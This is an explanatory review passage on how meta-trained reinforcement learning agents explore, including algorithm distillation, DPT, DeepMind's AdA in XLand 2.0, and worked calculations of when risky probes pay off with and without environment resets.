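The speed is weak evidence of how the agent searches. A3C explores by drawing actions at random from its own probabilities, and in these experiments it received a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. According to the LessWrong post, the distilled agent probably learned little beyond a simple rule: if a recent episode ended in reward, go back to that place, and otherwise wander like an incompetent learner. The post also predicts a few refinements, such as trying a different area after a failure.

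The post reports no experiments, but the rule would explain the dark-room results, including the short context, since one remembered success is enough to reveal the goal. It fits less easily with Key-to-Door, where the agent must find two places in the right order, or with a bandit test in which the agent coped with rewards that had shifted since training. The two readings differ less on inheritance than they seem to, because under both, an agent that has not yet found a reward moves much as the source did when it was a beginner.

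Later researchers treat some of this copying as a defect. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) point out that the source changes its policy in small steps, so it keeps repeating poor actions for many episodes after it discovers something useful, and the distilled network copies the delay. Their remedy, DICP, also trains the network to predict what each action will lead to. Before acting, the agent samples several candidate actions, simulates their consequences and takes the first step of the most promising path. The agent can depart from the source's behavior because predicting how a room works doesn't require copying how the source acted in it. DICP did better than plain distillation in the dark rooms and on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks.

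### Predicting the best action instead

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a given state from a record of interactions with the task. The record may come from a novice playing at random, but DPT is not trained to copy the novice's actions. The designers can supply the best action because they know where the goal is.

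DPT explores even though its training has no explicit objective for exploration. When the record is empty, the best first step could be left or right, depending on where the goal is, so the network divides its probability between the two. The agent samples an action from those probabilities, and what it then observes makes the next prediction more precise.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this amounts to posterior sampling, the many-state form of Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the network as, in effect, drawing one task that fits the record and following the best policy for it. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly. For tasks with many states, it also assumes that the network takes into account its earlier actions in the same episode. Otherwise the agent might step towards one guessed goal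 and then towards another on the next move. The experiments used a simpler version that does not take those actions into account. The shuffling test that Chen, Du and colleagues ran on DPT is another reason to regard the equivalence as an ideal.

DPT explored well in practice, matching UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits. On unseen goals in the 10 by 10 dark room, it solved tasks faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². When the researchers gave it a record of random play that averaged 1.1 points, it scored 61.5.

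DPT can also explore better than the learner whose records it was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained it on bandits whose arms had related payoffs, so that pulling one arm revealed something about others. The records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored these relations. DPT learned the relations and clearly beat the sampler, coming close to an algorithm that was given the structure in advance.

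A second theorem, which helps explain this, shows that under the same ideal conditions it makes no difference which learner produced the records, as long as the learners cover the same possibilities and chose their actions using only what they had observed. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general framework that distinguishes the algorithm that fills the context from the expert algorithm that the network imitates. DPT keeps these roles separate, whereas in algorithm distillation a single learner has both, so the network also copies how that learner explores.

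Lee and colleagues also tested records that broke the theorem's condition. When they mixed expert actions into the training records, the network chose more cautiously from a fixed record, like a rule that prefers arms with a good guaranteed minimum over arms that might be excellent.

Posterior sampling, however, never takes an action only to gain information, because the best policy for a known task contains no such actions. In Mutti and Tamar's example of the traveller in the dark, someone who already knows the terrain has no reason to light the torch. If no training answer includes lighting it, an ideal DPT won't light it either. It will pick a plausible terrain and act as though that choice were correct. A wrong choice would do little harm in a dark room but could be fatal near a cliff. This weakness follows from the theory, but Lee and colleagues did not test for it.

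### Exploration without a learner

Collecting thousands of learning histories takes a lot of computation. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) generate synthetic histories instead. They take a demonstrator that can already do the task and replace all its actions with random ones, then gradually replace fewer. The result resembles a learner's history, though the demonstrator learned nothing. A transformer trained on these synthetic histories could find new goals by trial and error in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

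The demonstrator does not have to perform well. In one test some of the noise never faded, so even the best behaviour in the Dark Room data earned only 6.36 points per episode, but the trained agent reached 14.08. It had evidently learned something about the direction of improvement that let it improve beyond the last example.

In Key-to-Door, a demonstrator that rarely reached the door produced an agent that learned to find the key but not the door. Performance also depended on how quickly the noise faded, and was best when it faded over about 2,000 episodes per task. Zisman and colleagues suggest that a faster schedule shows too little exploration, while a slower one makes the improvement too gradual to detect.

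In this method, the designers choose the exploration directly. Zisman and colleagues used uniform noise, which can select any available action. A designer could exclude dangerous actions, but would need to know which ones they are, and nobody seems to have tried this.

In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) return to expert demonstrations and find a way to get exploratory behavior from them. In their example, someone asks a robot for "a cup" when several are in view. The robot should try one cup after another, without waving its arm at random, picking up a plate or returning to a cup it has already offered.

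Their network sees the states the agent has visited, along with a number that says how much new ground the expert's next moves would add. Where the states can be listed, the measure of ground covered is

$$\text{cov}(h) = \left(\sum_{s} \frac{1}{N(s;h)+\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

where *N*(*s*; *h*) is the number of visits to state *s* in the history *h*, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A first visit raises this measure much more than a tenth. During training, the network learns which expert actions go with high coverage and which with low. Afterwards the user sets the number high, and the agent picks expert behaviours that differ from those it has already tried.

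Ordinary imitation of experts had no such signal, and Wagenmaker and colleagues found that adding the history could make its performance much worse. With the coverage number, the agent needed a half to a third as many attempts to find a hidden task in simulated household scenes. On a real robot arm that had to touch each of two objects within five attempts, it succeeded about 40% more often than ordinary imitation. In a simulated maze, raising or lowering the number changed how many regions the agent visited.

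This agent mostly does things an expert would do, which ought to keep it from sticking a wet mop in an electrical outlet. But the experts acted in their own surroundings, and exploration that was safe there may be dangerous elsewhere. For example, an agent that has learned to lift every cup in turn could scald someone if one of them is full of boiling water.

### Harmful trials in the data

None of these experiments measured whether an agent copies dangerous behaviour. The dark rooms contain nothing the agent can damage, and every episode ends in a reset. The claims below are inferred from how the methods work.

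Suppose every training room has a pit in the same corner, and falling in loses many points. A well-trained RL² agent would avoid that corner from its first step in a new room, because falling in lowered its score during training. The source algorithm in distillation starts from scratch in each room, so it falls in and has to learn again to avoid the pit. The histories contain thousands of these falls, and the network lowers its loss by predicting them.

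The copy might fall into the pit less often than the source did. Laskin and colleagues cut their training examples from random points in the histories, so a network with an empty context has to predict a mixture of the source's early behaviour and its later behaviour, when it had learned to avoid the pit. Leaving episodes out of the histories would also reduce falls. If the source fell 200 times over 2,000 episodes, a history made of every tenth episode would show about 20 falls. An agent that learned at this faster pace would do a tenth of the damage where episodes reset, but without resets it could not recover from even one fall.

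DPT would do better with this pit, since the best action never leads into it. If the pit moved from room to room, DPT could fall in, because it would act on a guess about where the pit was.

One advantage of distillation is that developers can search the dataset for harmful trials before training begins. They cannot do this with RL², because its exploratory actions emerge only during training. Developers could filter out the harmful trials before distillation, but existing filters select data by other criteria.

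Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, score each history for improvement and stability, and keep the high scorers more often. The filter raised the returns of algorithm distillation by an average of 8.8% across four dark-room tasks. When 30% of the histories came from agents that acted at random, the average gain was 27.8%, and in Dark Room it was 90.7%. Bad data clearly does pass into the agent, and removing some of it helps. The improvement score is

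$$\text{Improvement} = \frac{\bar{R} + (R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}})}{2R_{\max}}$$

where the top line adds the average return per episode to the gap between the best and worst episodes, and *R*max is the highest return available in that task. Stability falls when an episode earns less than the one before it.

These measures can favour a history that contains a disaster. Suppose returns rise steadily over ten episodes from 5 to 20, the maximum. If the first episode had gone badly wrong and earned 0 instead, the average would drop by 0.5 but the gap would grow by 5, so the improvement score would rise by about 0.11. Stability wouldn't change, because there is no earlier episode to compare with the first. The filter would therefore be more likely to keep the history with the disastrous start. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed the filter to raise returns, and they say that current methods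 are inadequate where safety is critical.

A safety filter would have to look for harm directly, but deleting every harmful trial might leave the agent with no examples of a learner detecting danger and backing away. Imitators of experts failed for a similar reason, because their training data contained no examples of searching. Labelling the harmful trials and keeping them would preserve those examples. Under the original loss, however, the labels would only help the network predict the source's mistakes, so training would also have to teach the network to act on them.

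## How did AdA explore when a wrong experiment spoiled the task?

An experiment can spoil the task in the training world of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), unlike in a dark room. Bringing two objects together may produce what the agent needs or destroy them both, and the agent often can't tell which until it tries. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* is mainly about how fast AdA learns, but its tasks also show unusually clearly how a meta-trained agent experiments when mistakes matter, though a reset undoes each mistake within 40 seconds.

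### A world with hidden rules

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a 3D simulation of plateaus, drops and loose objects. It sees this world in the first person, as an image of 72 by 96 pixels, and can walk, look around, and push or lift things. The objects come in four shapes and three colours. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, which the agent receives in coded form. The agent earns reward while the goal is met.

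The effects of the agent's actions depend on *production rules*, which differ from task to task. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the objects named in it disappear and the listed ones appear. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come within a metre of each other might vanish and leave a purple cube. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the objects that disappear. A rule can be visible to the agent, partly hidden or fully hidden. When it is fully hidden, the agent knows only that the rule exists.

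The Adaptive Agents Team generated the training tasks with a program. For a single player, the program draws a goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger to make the objects the goal requires. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractors, which are objects the chain never uses. Then it adds dead-end rules, which use up either distractors or objects the agent will need and produce only distractors, so triggering one may make the task unsolvable. The team added these rules to discourage the agent from "indiscriminately triggering all production rules". Finally, the program hides parts of the rules at random.

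At least 10⁴⁰ combinations of goals and rules are possible. The team drew 500,000 of them in advance and combined them with 50,000 layouts, which gave AdA a pool of 25 billion training tasks.

An episode lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task, and the agent acts 7.5 times a second. The episode always runs its full length, so an agent that destroys a vital object after three seconds has to wait for the reset. Further mistakes can do no more harm in that episode, and an ideal learner would spend the remaining time on other experiments. At the reset, every object returns to its starting place. The agent faces a different direction, but nothing else changes, so what it has learned about the rules still holds.

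### Memory, curriculum and scale

A training lifetime consists of one to six episodes. AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its earlier internal activity. It reaches back 1,800 steps, or six of the longest episodes. The team also tried a plain recurrent network, like RL²'s, but it did not learn to adapt in XLand 2.0. Letting that network look up stored moments closed most of the performance gap with the Transformer-XL.

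AdA's objective is close to that of RL², since AdA learns from all the reward in a lifetime. The version that played alone had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, which took four weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips. For the first four billion steps, it also learned to match the choices of a teacher, a smaller agent that had already trained for a week. Having a teacher was important for large networks. In a separate comparison, the largest network did worse than a much smaller one when both trained from scratch, but better when both had a teacher.

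AdA had not converged when its training ended, so it is unclear how close it came to the Bayes-adaptive policy.

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. AdA's curriculum, prioritised level replay, therefore keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks that rate highly for *fitness*, and the agent trains only on those. Fitness measures how wrong the agent's expectations turn out to be:

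$$\text{fitness}_t = \left|\, r_t + \gamma\,\hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \,\right|$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *v̂*ₜ is the future reward that the agent expects at that step, and γ is the discount. The result is large when a step goes much better or much worse than the agent expected. To rate a task, the curriculum averages this quantity over only the last episode of a lifetime. The team found that this worked best, likely because an agent makes many wrong predictions early on even when it is exploring well, they suggest.

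As a result, a task that AdA ruined in every first episode but played smoothly in every last one would have low fitness, just like a task it played well from the start, and would drop out of the archive. The curriculum selects for agents that end well, regardless of what they broke earlier. The training reward still counts the early episodes, so the damage does lower AdA's reward.

### How fast AdA improved, compared with people

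The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with layouts and combinations of goal and rules that it had not met in training. They scored it by dividing its reward in the last episode of each lifetime by the reward of a reference agent trained on those tasks. AdA scored higher with more episodes on over 80% of the tasks. The published version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* adds that AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one episode and on 72% with 13 episodes, more than twice as many episodes as in any training lifetime.

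The number of episodes in training limits how long AdA keeps learning. Agents that trained on at most six episodes stopped improving after about 13. When the team raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, agents kept improving over lifetimes of more than half an hour. A longer training lifetime helped even without the extra memory, which suggests the agent had learned a better way to explore and refine.

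For the comparison with people, the team wrote 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people can't erase their memory of a task, each player had only one lifetime per task, lasting one, two, three, five or eight episodes. Median scores rose with the number of episodes for both the players and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply.

This is stronger evidence that AdA learns on a human timescale than that either side plays better. Some players had lag because they played over a network, but the players saw a much sharper image than AdA did and had unlimited time before each episode to read the goal and any visible rules. The team also rescaled each side's results by its own range, to compare how fast they improved separately from how well they played.

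People and AdA each solved a task that the other could not. People solved "Spacer tool", in which the player must bring two objects together but destroys them by lifting or touching them, so has to push them with a third object. The team explain AdA's failure by noting that its training tasks almost never called for a tool. AdA solved a version of "Small workstation", in which the player assembles objects on top of a tall plateau and can easily knock one off the edge. All the rules of that task were visible, so people probably spoiled it through imprecise control rather than by experimenting.

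Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers on meta-learning often illustrate their performance measures without defining them. AdA's measure is clearly defined, but it covers only the last episode. An agent that spoils a task seven times and solves it on the eighth gets the same score as one that solves it all eight times. The measure is reasonable for judging how well AdA eventually learns, but it omits the damage done while learning.

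### "Wrong pair disappears", episode by episode

In the hand-made task "Wrong pair disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one in the world at the start. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects turns into the cube on contact, and another pair, which includes an object needed to make the cube, vanishes on contact. The layout also limits what the player can see and has drops that the player can't climb back up.

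The Adaptive Agents Team trace one lifetime of three episodes, each 20 seconds long.

1. AdA starts with no experience of the task. It picks up an object, carries it to another and puts the two together. They are the wrong pair, so both disappear. The agent can't make the cube now, and it scores 0.
2. The reset brings the objects back. AdA combines the right pair, gets its cube and scores 13.
3. AdA repeats the solution by a more efficient route and scores 16.

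The team call this exploration "hypothesis-driven", meaning that AdA tries different combinations in a structured way instead of just bumping into things. They saw the same pattern in many of the hand-made tasks. AdA doesn't always behave this way, because it chooses its actions partly at random. According to the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, its videos show common patterns of behaviour and do not represent every episode.

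An easier version of the task helps show whether the first episode's mistake was avoidable. In this version, the player sees the form of the rules, and only the objects they involve are hidden. Suppose the world contains just three objects, A, B and C, and the player has time to test more than one pair. A and B make the cube, B and C destroy each other, and A and C do nothing.

The player cannot tell the three pairs apart, so its first choice is equally likely to make the cube, ruin the task or do nothing. If nothing happens, two pairs remain, and one of them ruins the task. The chance of ruining the task in the first episode is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or one half. Skill cannot reduce this risk, and the player can avoid it only by touching nothing, which earns no reward.

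After a dead end, the player knows which pair caused it. Of the other two pairs, one makes the cube and the other is harmless, so the player can test both in the next episode without risk. Spoiling one episode to learn this is worthwhile if the objects come back in the next. If they did not, the player would learn which pair to avoid only when it could no longer make the cube.

A careful agent would also have risked AdA's first mistake, because the task offers no safer experiment and no reward for waiting. The mistake therefore doesn't show that AdA lacked caution.

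A demonstration can replace the spoiled episode. The team let an expert agent control AdA's character for the first episode while AdA received the observations, then gave control back to AdA. When a solution took one or two rules, AdA often triggered the right rule immediately afterwards. It also played optimally in "Irreversible production", which needs three rules and contains several dead ends. The team think this was because the objects for the last step happened to lie close together. In other tasks with three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of the steps and went back to experimenting.

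### Tasks in which acting does the damage

Several other hand-made tasks allow the player to do something that it can't repair before the reset.

| Task | What goes wrong | What good play requires |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible production | Several hidden rules leave the task unsolvable | Triggering the right rules in order |
| Same signature: two dead ends | Two of the three hidden rules leave the task unsolvable | Triggering only the third |
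| Protect the egg | Other spheres destroy the one yellow sphere on contact, and they multiply when they touch each other or come near the player | Holding the yellow sphere and keeping the others off it |
| Push, don't lift | Lifting an object destroys it | Pushing objects with the body |
| Don't act | Touching or lifting an object destroys it and ends the reward | Leaving both objects alone |
| Don't peek | Looking at an object destroys it and ends the reward | Looking at nothing but the sky |

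"Two dead ends" is one of four tasks that look identical at the start. They have the same layout, objects and goal, and each has three fully hidden rules. In one task, a single rule makes the goal object. In another, the player has to trigger all three rules. In a third, the player has to destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, because otherwise the sphere and the goal object destroy each other as soon as nothing blocks the line between them. Triggering a rule may be necessary or may spoil the task, and the agent can't tell which from its first observations. An agent that never triggered a rule would avoid the dead ends but fail all four tasks, since each requires at least one.

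In "Don't act", the goal already holds when the episode begins, so the player earns reward from the start and has no reason to do anything. It can tell this without knowing the hidden rules, because it observes its own reward at every step. An agent that picks something up in this task has therefore made an avoidable mistake. This makes "Don't act" a much better test of restraint than "Wrong pair disappears", where even the best player causes dead ends.

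"Don't peek" rests on the same idea but is harder, because AdA learns by looking around, and in this task looking around spoils the task. The agent also faces a random direction after each reset, so some episodes may begin with an object already in view.

The vast majority of AdA's training tasks require the player to lift things, but in "Push, don't lift", lifting destroys objects. An agent that kept its habit of lifting would destroy an object in every episode. To do well, it has to notice this and find another way to move things.

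*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* plots last-episode reward as curves for all 30 tasks but gives no table of values. High last-episode reward in "Don't act" would show that AdA can learn to leave things alone, but not how many times it broke something first. That missing count matters less in "Irreversible production", where some dead ends are unavoidable while AdA learns the task.

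The team describe one of AdA's exploration habits that persisted even though it hurt its performance. In a pair of navigation tasks, a yellow cube lies down a path to the right and a black cube down a path to the left, and the player can't see either cube when choosing a path. When the goal was the yellow cube, AdA tended to go left. According to the project's website, it often explored only the left path for several episodes and got no reward. The team suspect that training had given it a preference for black cubes or for the left. After a single demonstration by a human expert, AdA went to the yellow cube reliably.

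This is a small, harmless case of inheritance. AdA kept to its habit even after the first failed episode gave it evidence against doing so. The preference was also specific, and nobody designed it. The team noticed it only because they had built two tasks that were identical apart from the goal.

### Does the training favour action over restraint?

The task generator gives every single-player task a chain of at least one rule that the agent has to trigger before the goal's objects exist. An agent that stands still will usually earn nothing, although some negated goals, such as keeping two objects apart, may hold from the start. Tasks like "Don't act" must therefore be rare in training.

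The reward also gives AdA no reason to protect objects it doesn't need. AdA earns reward when the goal holds, and when it breaks an object, it loses only the reward that the object would have made possible. It can therefore learn to protect the objects it needs, but dead-end rules that use up only distractors don't lower its score.

The dead-end rules discourage careless action, though how well they can do so depends on whether AdA can see them. AdA can read visible rules to learn which combinations to avoid, but if the rules are hidden, it has to try something before it can be selective. The rules encourage AdA to choose experiments well and not to repeat bad ones, and give it little reason to avoid experimenting altogether. "Irreversible production" has a version with hidden rules and one with visible rules. Counting the dead ends in each would separate mistakes AdA makes because it doesn't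 know the rules from mistakes it makes despite seeing them.

The team used a second curriculum, *no-op filtering*, in several of their smaller experiments. It compares the agent with a no-op (no-operation) policy, which does nothing. Each plays a proposed task ten times, for one episode each time, and the agent trains on the task only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| The idle policy must not do too well | Its best run earns at most 1.1 times the episode's duration |
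| The agent must not do too well | At most 5 of its 10 runs earn 0.4 times the duration or more |
| The agent must differ from the idle policy | At least 1 run beats every idle run, or at least 3 runs fall below every idle run, by 0.01 times the duration |
| The agent's results must vary | Its best and worst runs differ by at least 0.01 times the duration |

Judging by its values, this filter does not seem to remove every task in which inaction is best. If a player can earn at most one unit of reward per unit of time, the idle policy can never exceed the limit of 1.1, so the first condition excludes nothing. The third condition explicitly admits tasks in which the agent does worse than one that never moves.

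Suppose that in a task like "Don't act", the agent meddles early in six of its ten runs. Those six fall below the idle policy, only four runs do well, and the results vary, so the task passes. The filter would then train the agent on the restraint it lacks. Once the agent leaves the objects alone in most runs, the task fails the second condition and drops out, just as a task that required action would once the agent did well in most runs. The third condition still slightly favours action, because a task can pass it with one run above the idle policy but needs three if the runs are below it.

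So the comparison with inaction doesn't itself train AdA to meddle. It can't train much restraint either, because it only selects from the tasks the generator supplies. In any case, the team used prioritised level replay, which makes no such comparison, to train the agent it measured against people. The bias towards action comes mainly from the tasks and the reward.

### AdA could see how many episodes remained

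An ideal learner would treat its first episode differently if it knew that seven more were coming. AdA had the information it needed to do this, because its inputs at every step included the time left in the current episode, the time until the last episode began, and the number of episodes left, which was given exactly up to five and as "more than five" beyond that.

The team compared AdA's scores in the first of eight episodes with its scores when it had only one episode. If AdA had been giving up early reward to learn more, it should have scored lower in the first of eight. The scores were almost identical across the whole range of test tasks, so AdA does not seem to use the number of remaining episodes in a way that affects its score.

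The discount may be part of the reason. AdA's training discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the discount continues across resets. A reward 20 seconds away counts for about 22% of an immediate one, and a reward 40 seconds away counts for about 5%. At the start of a 40-second episode, everything after the next reset makes up about a twentieth of what the outer loop trains the agent to maximize, so losing that episode to improve the next five seems not to be worthwhile. The Adaptive Agents Team acknowledge that this discounting, together with counting the reward from every episode, may have discouraged deliberate sacrifice. They also point out that AdA's behaviour may be optimal for these tasks.

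Both explanations are plausible, and the wrong-pair example shows why the second could be right. Trying a pair is the best move whether eight episodes remain or one, because waiting earns nothing. The number of episodes left should change an agent's choice only when it already has something to lose, and that is rare in XLand 2.0.

AdA shows little sign of deliberately spoiling its early episodes because more are coming, as an agent with free exploration episodes might. That is good for safety, but AdA also shows no sign of becoming more careful when no resets are left. Telling an agent that it has no resets left is not a safeguard if it explores the same way regardless.

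The comparison is limited evidence about deployment. Similar scores can hide different behaviour, since an agent might take different risks and earn the same on average. The single episode also ends within 40 seconds, and the study includes no long lifetimes without resets, so AdA never has to keep acting in a world it has damaged.

The team did not report how often AdA ran into dead ends, whether that rate fell from one episode to the next, or what the agent did for the rest of an episode after spoiling the task. The multiplayer tasks would have allowed one more measurement. In "Coordinated production with deadends", each of two players destroys one of the starting objects by getting near it, so one player's mistake ruins the task for both. But the players share a goal, so the one who makes the mistake also loses reward, and AdA never trained on tasks in which its experiments hurt only someone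 else.

Other researchers can now run experiments of this kind with little compute. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) is an open-source family of gridworlds with a similar system of goals and rules, also hidden from the agent. It includes millions of ready-made tasks and baseline agents with recurrent memories, and it runs at millions of steps per second. It adds no evidence about AdA itself, but a researcher could use it to count how often an agent spoils its task, and then lengthen the episodes until the agent can no longer rely on a reset to restore the task.

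## When is a risky probe the best move, and what changes without resets?

In AdA's dead-end tasks, even a careful player would risk ruining an episode, because the next reset restores every object. How much risk is worth taking depends on how many episodes remain, how the designers score them and whether the reset comes. A smaller example lets us calculate each effect.

### A button that may break the machine

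Suppose an agent plays K episodes on the same machine, which has a lever and an unmarked button. The lever always gives 0.5 points per episode. On some machines the button gives 1 point per episode, and on the others it breaks the machine, which then gives nothing for that episode. The probability that the button is good is q.

Suppose a reset repairs the machine after every episode, and the agent presses the button in the first. If the button is good, the agent keeps pressing it and earns K points. If it is bad, the agent loses that episode and pulls the lever in the other K − 1. The expected total is

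$$qK + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(K-1)$$

Pulling the lever in every episode earns K/2, so pressing the button is better whenever q is greater than 1/(K + 1). The agent loses half a point once if the button is bad but gains half a point in every episode if it is good, so over a long lifetime it is worth trying a button that will probably fail.

If nothing repairs the machine, pressing a bad button ends all further earnings. Pressing is then worth qK, which beats K/2 only when q is greater than 1/2. Lifetime length no longer affects the choice, because it scales the possible loss and gain equally.

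| | A reset follows | No reset follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing pays when | q > 1/(K + 1) | q > 1/2 |
| Expected total from pressing (K = 10, q = 0.2) | 5.6 | 2 |
| Total from the lever alone (K = 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of losing the machine for good (q = 0.2) | 0 | 80% |

With ten episodes and a one-in-five chance that the button is good, pressing it on average gains 0.6 points if resets follow and loses 3 if they don't.

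With resets, the best time to press the button is early. When n episodes remain, the threshold for q is 1/(n + 1), so at q = 0.2 the button is worth trying only while at least five episodes remain. A well-trained agent therefore takes its biggest risks when it has just arrived in a new environment and knows least about it.

### How the training set-up moves the threshold

Designers lower the threshold further if they score only the last episode. A good button then raises the final score from 0.5 to 1, and a bad one does no harm because a reset repairs the machine before the last episode. Pressing in the first episode is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 for any q above zero. E-RL², which ignores the rewards from its exploratory episodes, trains agents under such a rule. The rule encourages reckless presses only when the environment resets. If the machine stayed broken, the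 last episode would yield no reward after a bad press, and the threshold would return to 1/2.

Developers could also include lifetimes without resets in the training tasks. Let s be the share of such lifetimes, and suppose that the agent can't tell which kind it is in and that every episode counts. With K = 10 and q = 0.2, pressing is worth

$$5.6\,(1-s) + 2s = 5.6 - 3.6s$$

This exceeds the lever's 5 points when s is below 1/6. Below that share, the best policy still presses, and it permanently breaks 80% of the machines that nobody repairs. Longer training would only make the agent do this more reliably. The critical share depends heavily on q, rising from about 1% at q = 0.1 to about 63% at q = 0.4.

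The calculation changes if the agent can first use a harmless probe to find out whether resets happen. Suppose it can tell from one episode in which the lever is present but not pressed, by seeing whether the machine returns to its starting position. Waiting for that episode reduces the expected total from 5.6 to 5.5 where resets happen and saves 3 points where they don't. Waiting is therefore better than pressing at once if more than about 3% of lifetimes lack resets.

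A marker, such as a red lamp lit in every training lifetime without resets, would serve the same purpose. The best policy would be to press when the lamp is off and pull the lever when it is on. After deployment, the agent's choice would depend on how it interprets that cue in its new setting. A factory machine with no lamp would look safe to press, even if nobody repairs it.

Training may not teach the agent to use the lamp. An agent that ignores it and always presses loses 3 points in each lifetime without resets. If those lifetimes make up 1% of all lifetimes, the average loss is only 0.03 points, which is a weak signal for the outer loop. AdA could see how many episodes remained, but its scores barely depended on that number.

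### A sound decision from the wrong prior

An agent that breaks a machine that can't be repaired may be following the best possible policy for its training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues trained small networks that converged on Bayes-optimal behaviour, and in sample runs the networks still matched it over 30 steps after training on only 20. Where training converges like this, the distribution of training tasks acts as the agent's prior. The agent then fails because that prior doesn't match the new setting, and more training on the same tasks can't correct the mismatch.

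Evidence gradually corrects most errors in a prior. For example, a robot that wrongly expects the goal along the north wall finds nothing there and turns south. But an agent often can't learn that a loss is permanent until it has suffered the loss. Training entirely with resets gives an agent no reason to consider permanent damage, and trying a risky action won't necessarily reveal the danger.

Experiments with a simulated robot arm show how much can depend on recovery alone. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained the arm to move an object across a table, with goals closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. When they placed a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could recover it, and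 no run ended with it out of reach.

The shelf is the more informative comparison, because a reset returns a fallen object by definition. These agents were not meta-trained, so the experiment provides no evidence about inheritance, but it shows that a rate of mistakes that is harmless in one setting can be ruinous in another.

Shaik and Venkataraman also give a formula for the chance of staying out of traps. If the agent has a chance ε of entering one at each step, the chance that it is still free after *t* steps is

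$$P(\text{free after } t \text{ steps}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{t}$$

At a risk of 1% per step, an agent's chance of surviving is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. If the agent is reset every 100 steps, this chance returns to 100% at each reset. Without resets, the agent has to reduce its risk towards zero quickly to have a good chance of surviving in the long run.

A Bayes-optimal agent also has no separate response to being somewhere unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. In its example, one box of marbles has known payoffs that average zero, and another contains blue marbles of unknown value. A Bayesian agent might assume that each blue marble is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1, and it would then be indifferent between the boxes. An agent averse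 to ambiguity keeps several priors, values each box by its lowest expected payoff under any of them, and chooses the box with known payoffs.

In the button example, one prior could include resets and another could exclude them. Pressing is worth 5.6 with resets and 2 without, so a cautious agent would go by the 2 and pull the lever. If resets did happen, it would have lost 0.6 points by not pressing.

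Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents that received the outputs of several separately trained models, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. The agents learned how to respond to the disagreement and became sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision problems. The approach works only if the models disagree. If they were all trained with resets, they could all wrongly predict, for the same reason, that the button is worth pressing.

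### Would a broad enough task distribution remove the problem?

One reply is that developers should simply train on more kinds of environment, until the prior covers whatever the agent will meet. There is some theoretical support for this. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under the right prior *P* with Thompson sampling under a wrong prior *P′*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *H* decisions, the difference in expected reward is at most

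$$2H^{2}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P')$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities the two priors give any one event. If the TV is 0.001 and there are 20 decisions, using the wrong prior loses at most 0.8 of a possible 20 points. The bound is proved for bandits and extended to tasks with many states. It also covers other methods whose choices change gradually with their beliefs, but not every Bayesian algorithm.

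The bound is reassuring only when the priors are close. If every training lifetime had resets and none does after deployment, the distance between the priors is 1 and the bound is 800 points, forty times the most the agent could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound can't be much improved in the worst case.

Adding variety doesn't necessarily bring the priors closer together. If a developer added a thousand new kinds of task, all with resets, the share of lifetimes without resets would fall. In the button example, the best move depends on whether that share exceeds 1/6.

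Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study the extreme case of coverage, a theoretical agent called AIXI whose prior gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. They prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the single best one under some prior of this kind. The choice among these priors can therefore determine whether an agent presses every button it finds or never presses any.

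Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any chosen policy, such as always pulling the lever, this prior gives a large probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after a single departure. As long as the agent complies, it sees exactly what it would see in a harmless environment, so it never gets evidence that departing is safe. It departs only if it expects almost no reward from continuing.

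Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, but the result shows that the range of environments a prior covers is separate from the weight it gives each one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that an agent of this type keeps its prior's bias indefinitely. The same thesis says that dogmatic priors are possible for any class of environments with unrecoverable losses if the designer is free to choose the weights. A broad task distribution can therefore help, but developers still have to decide how much of it to devote to irreversible settings, which requires some idea of how common those will be.

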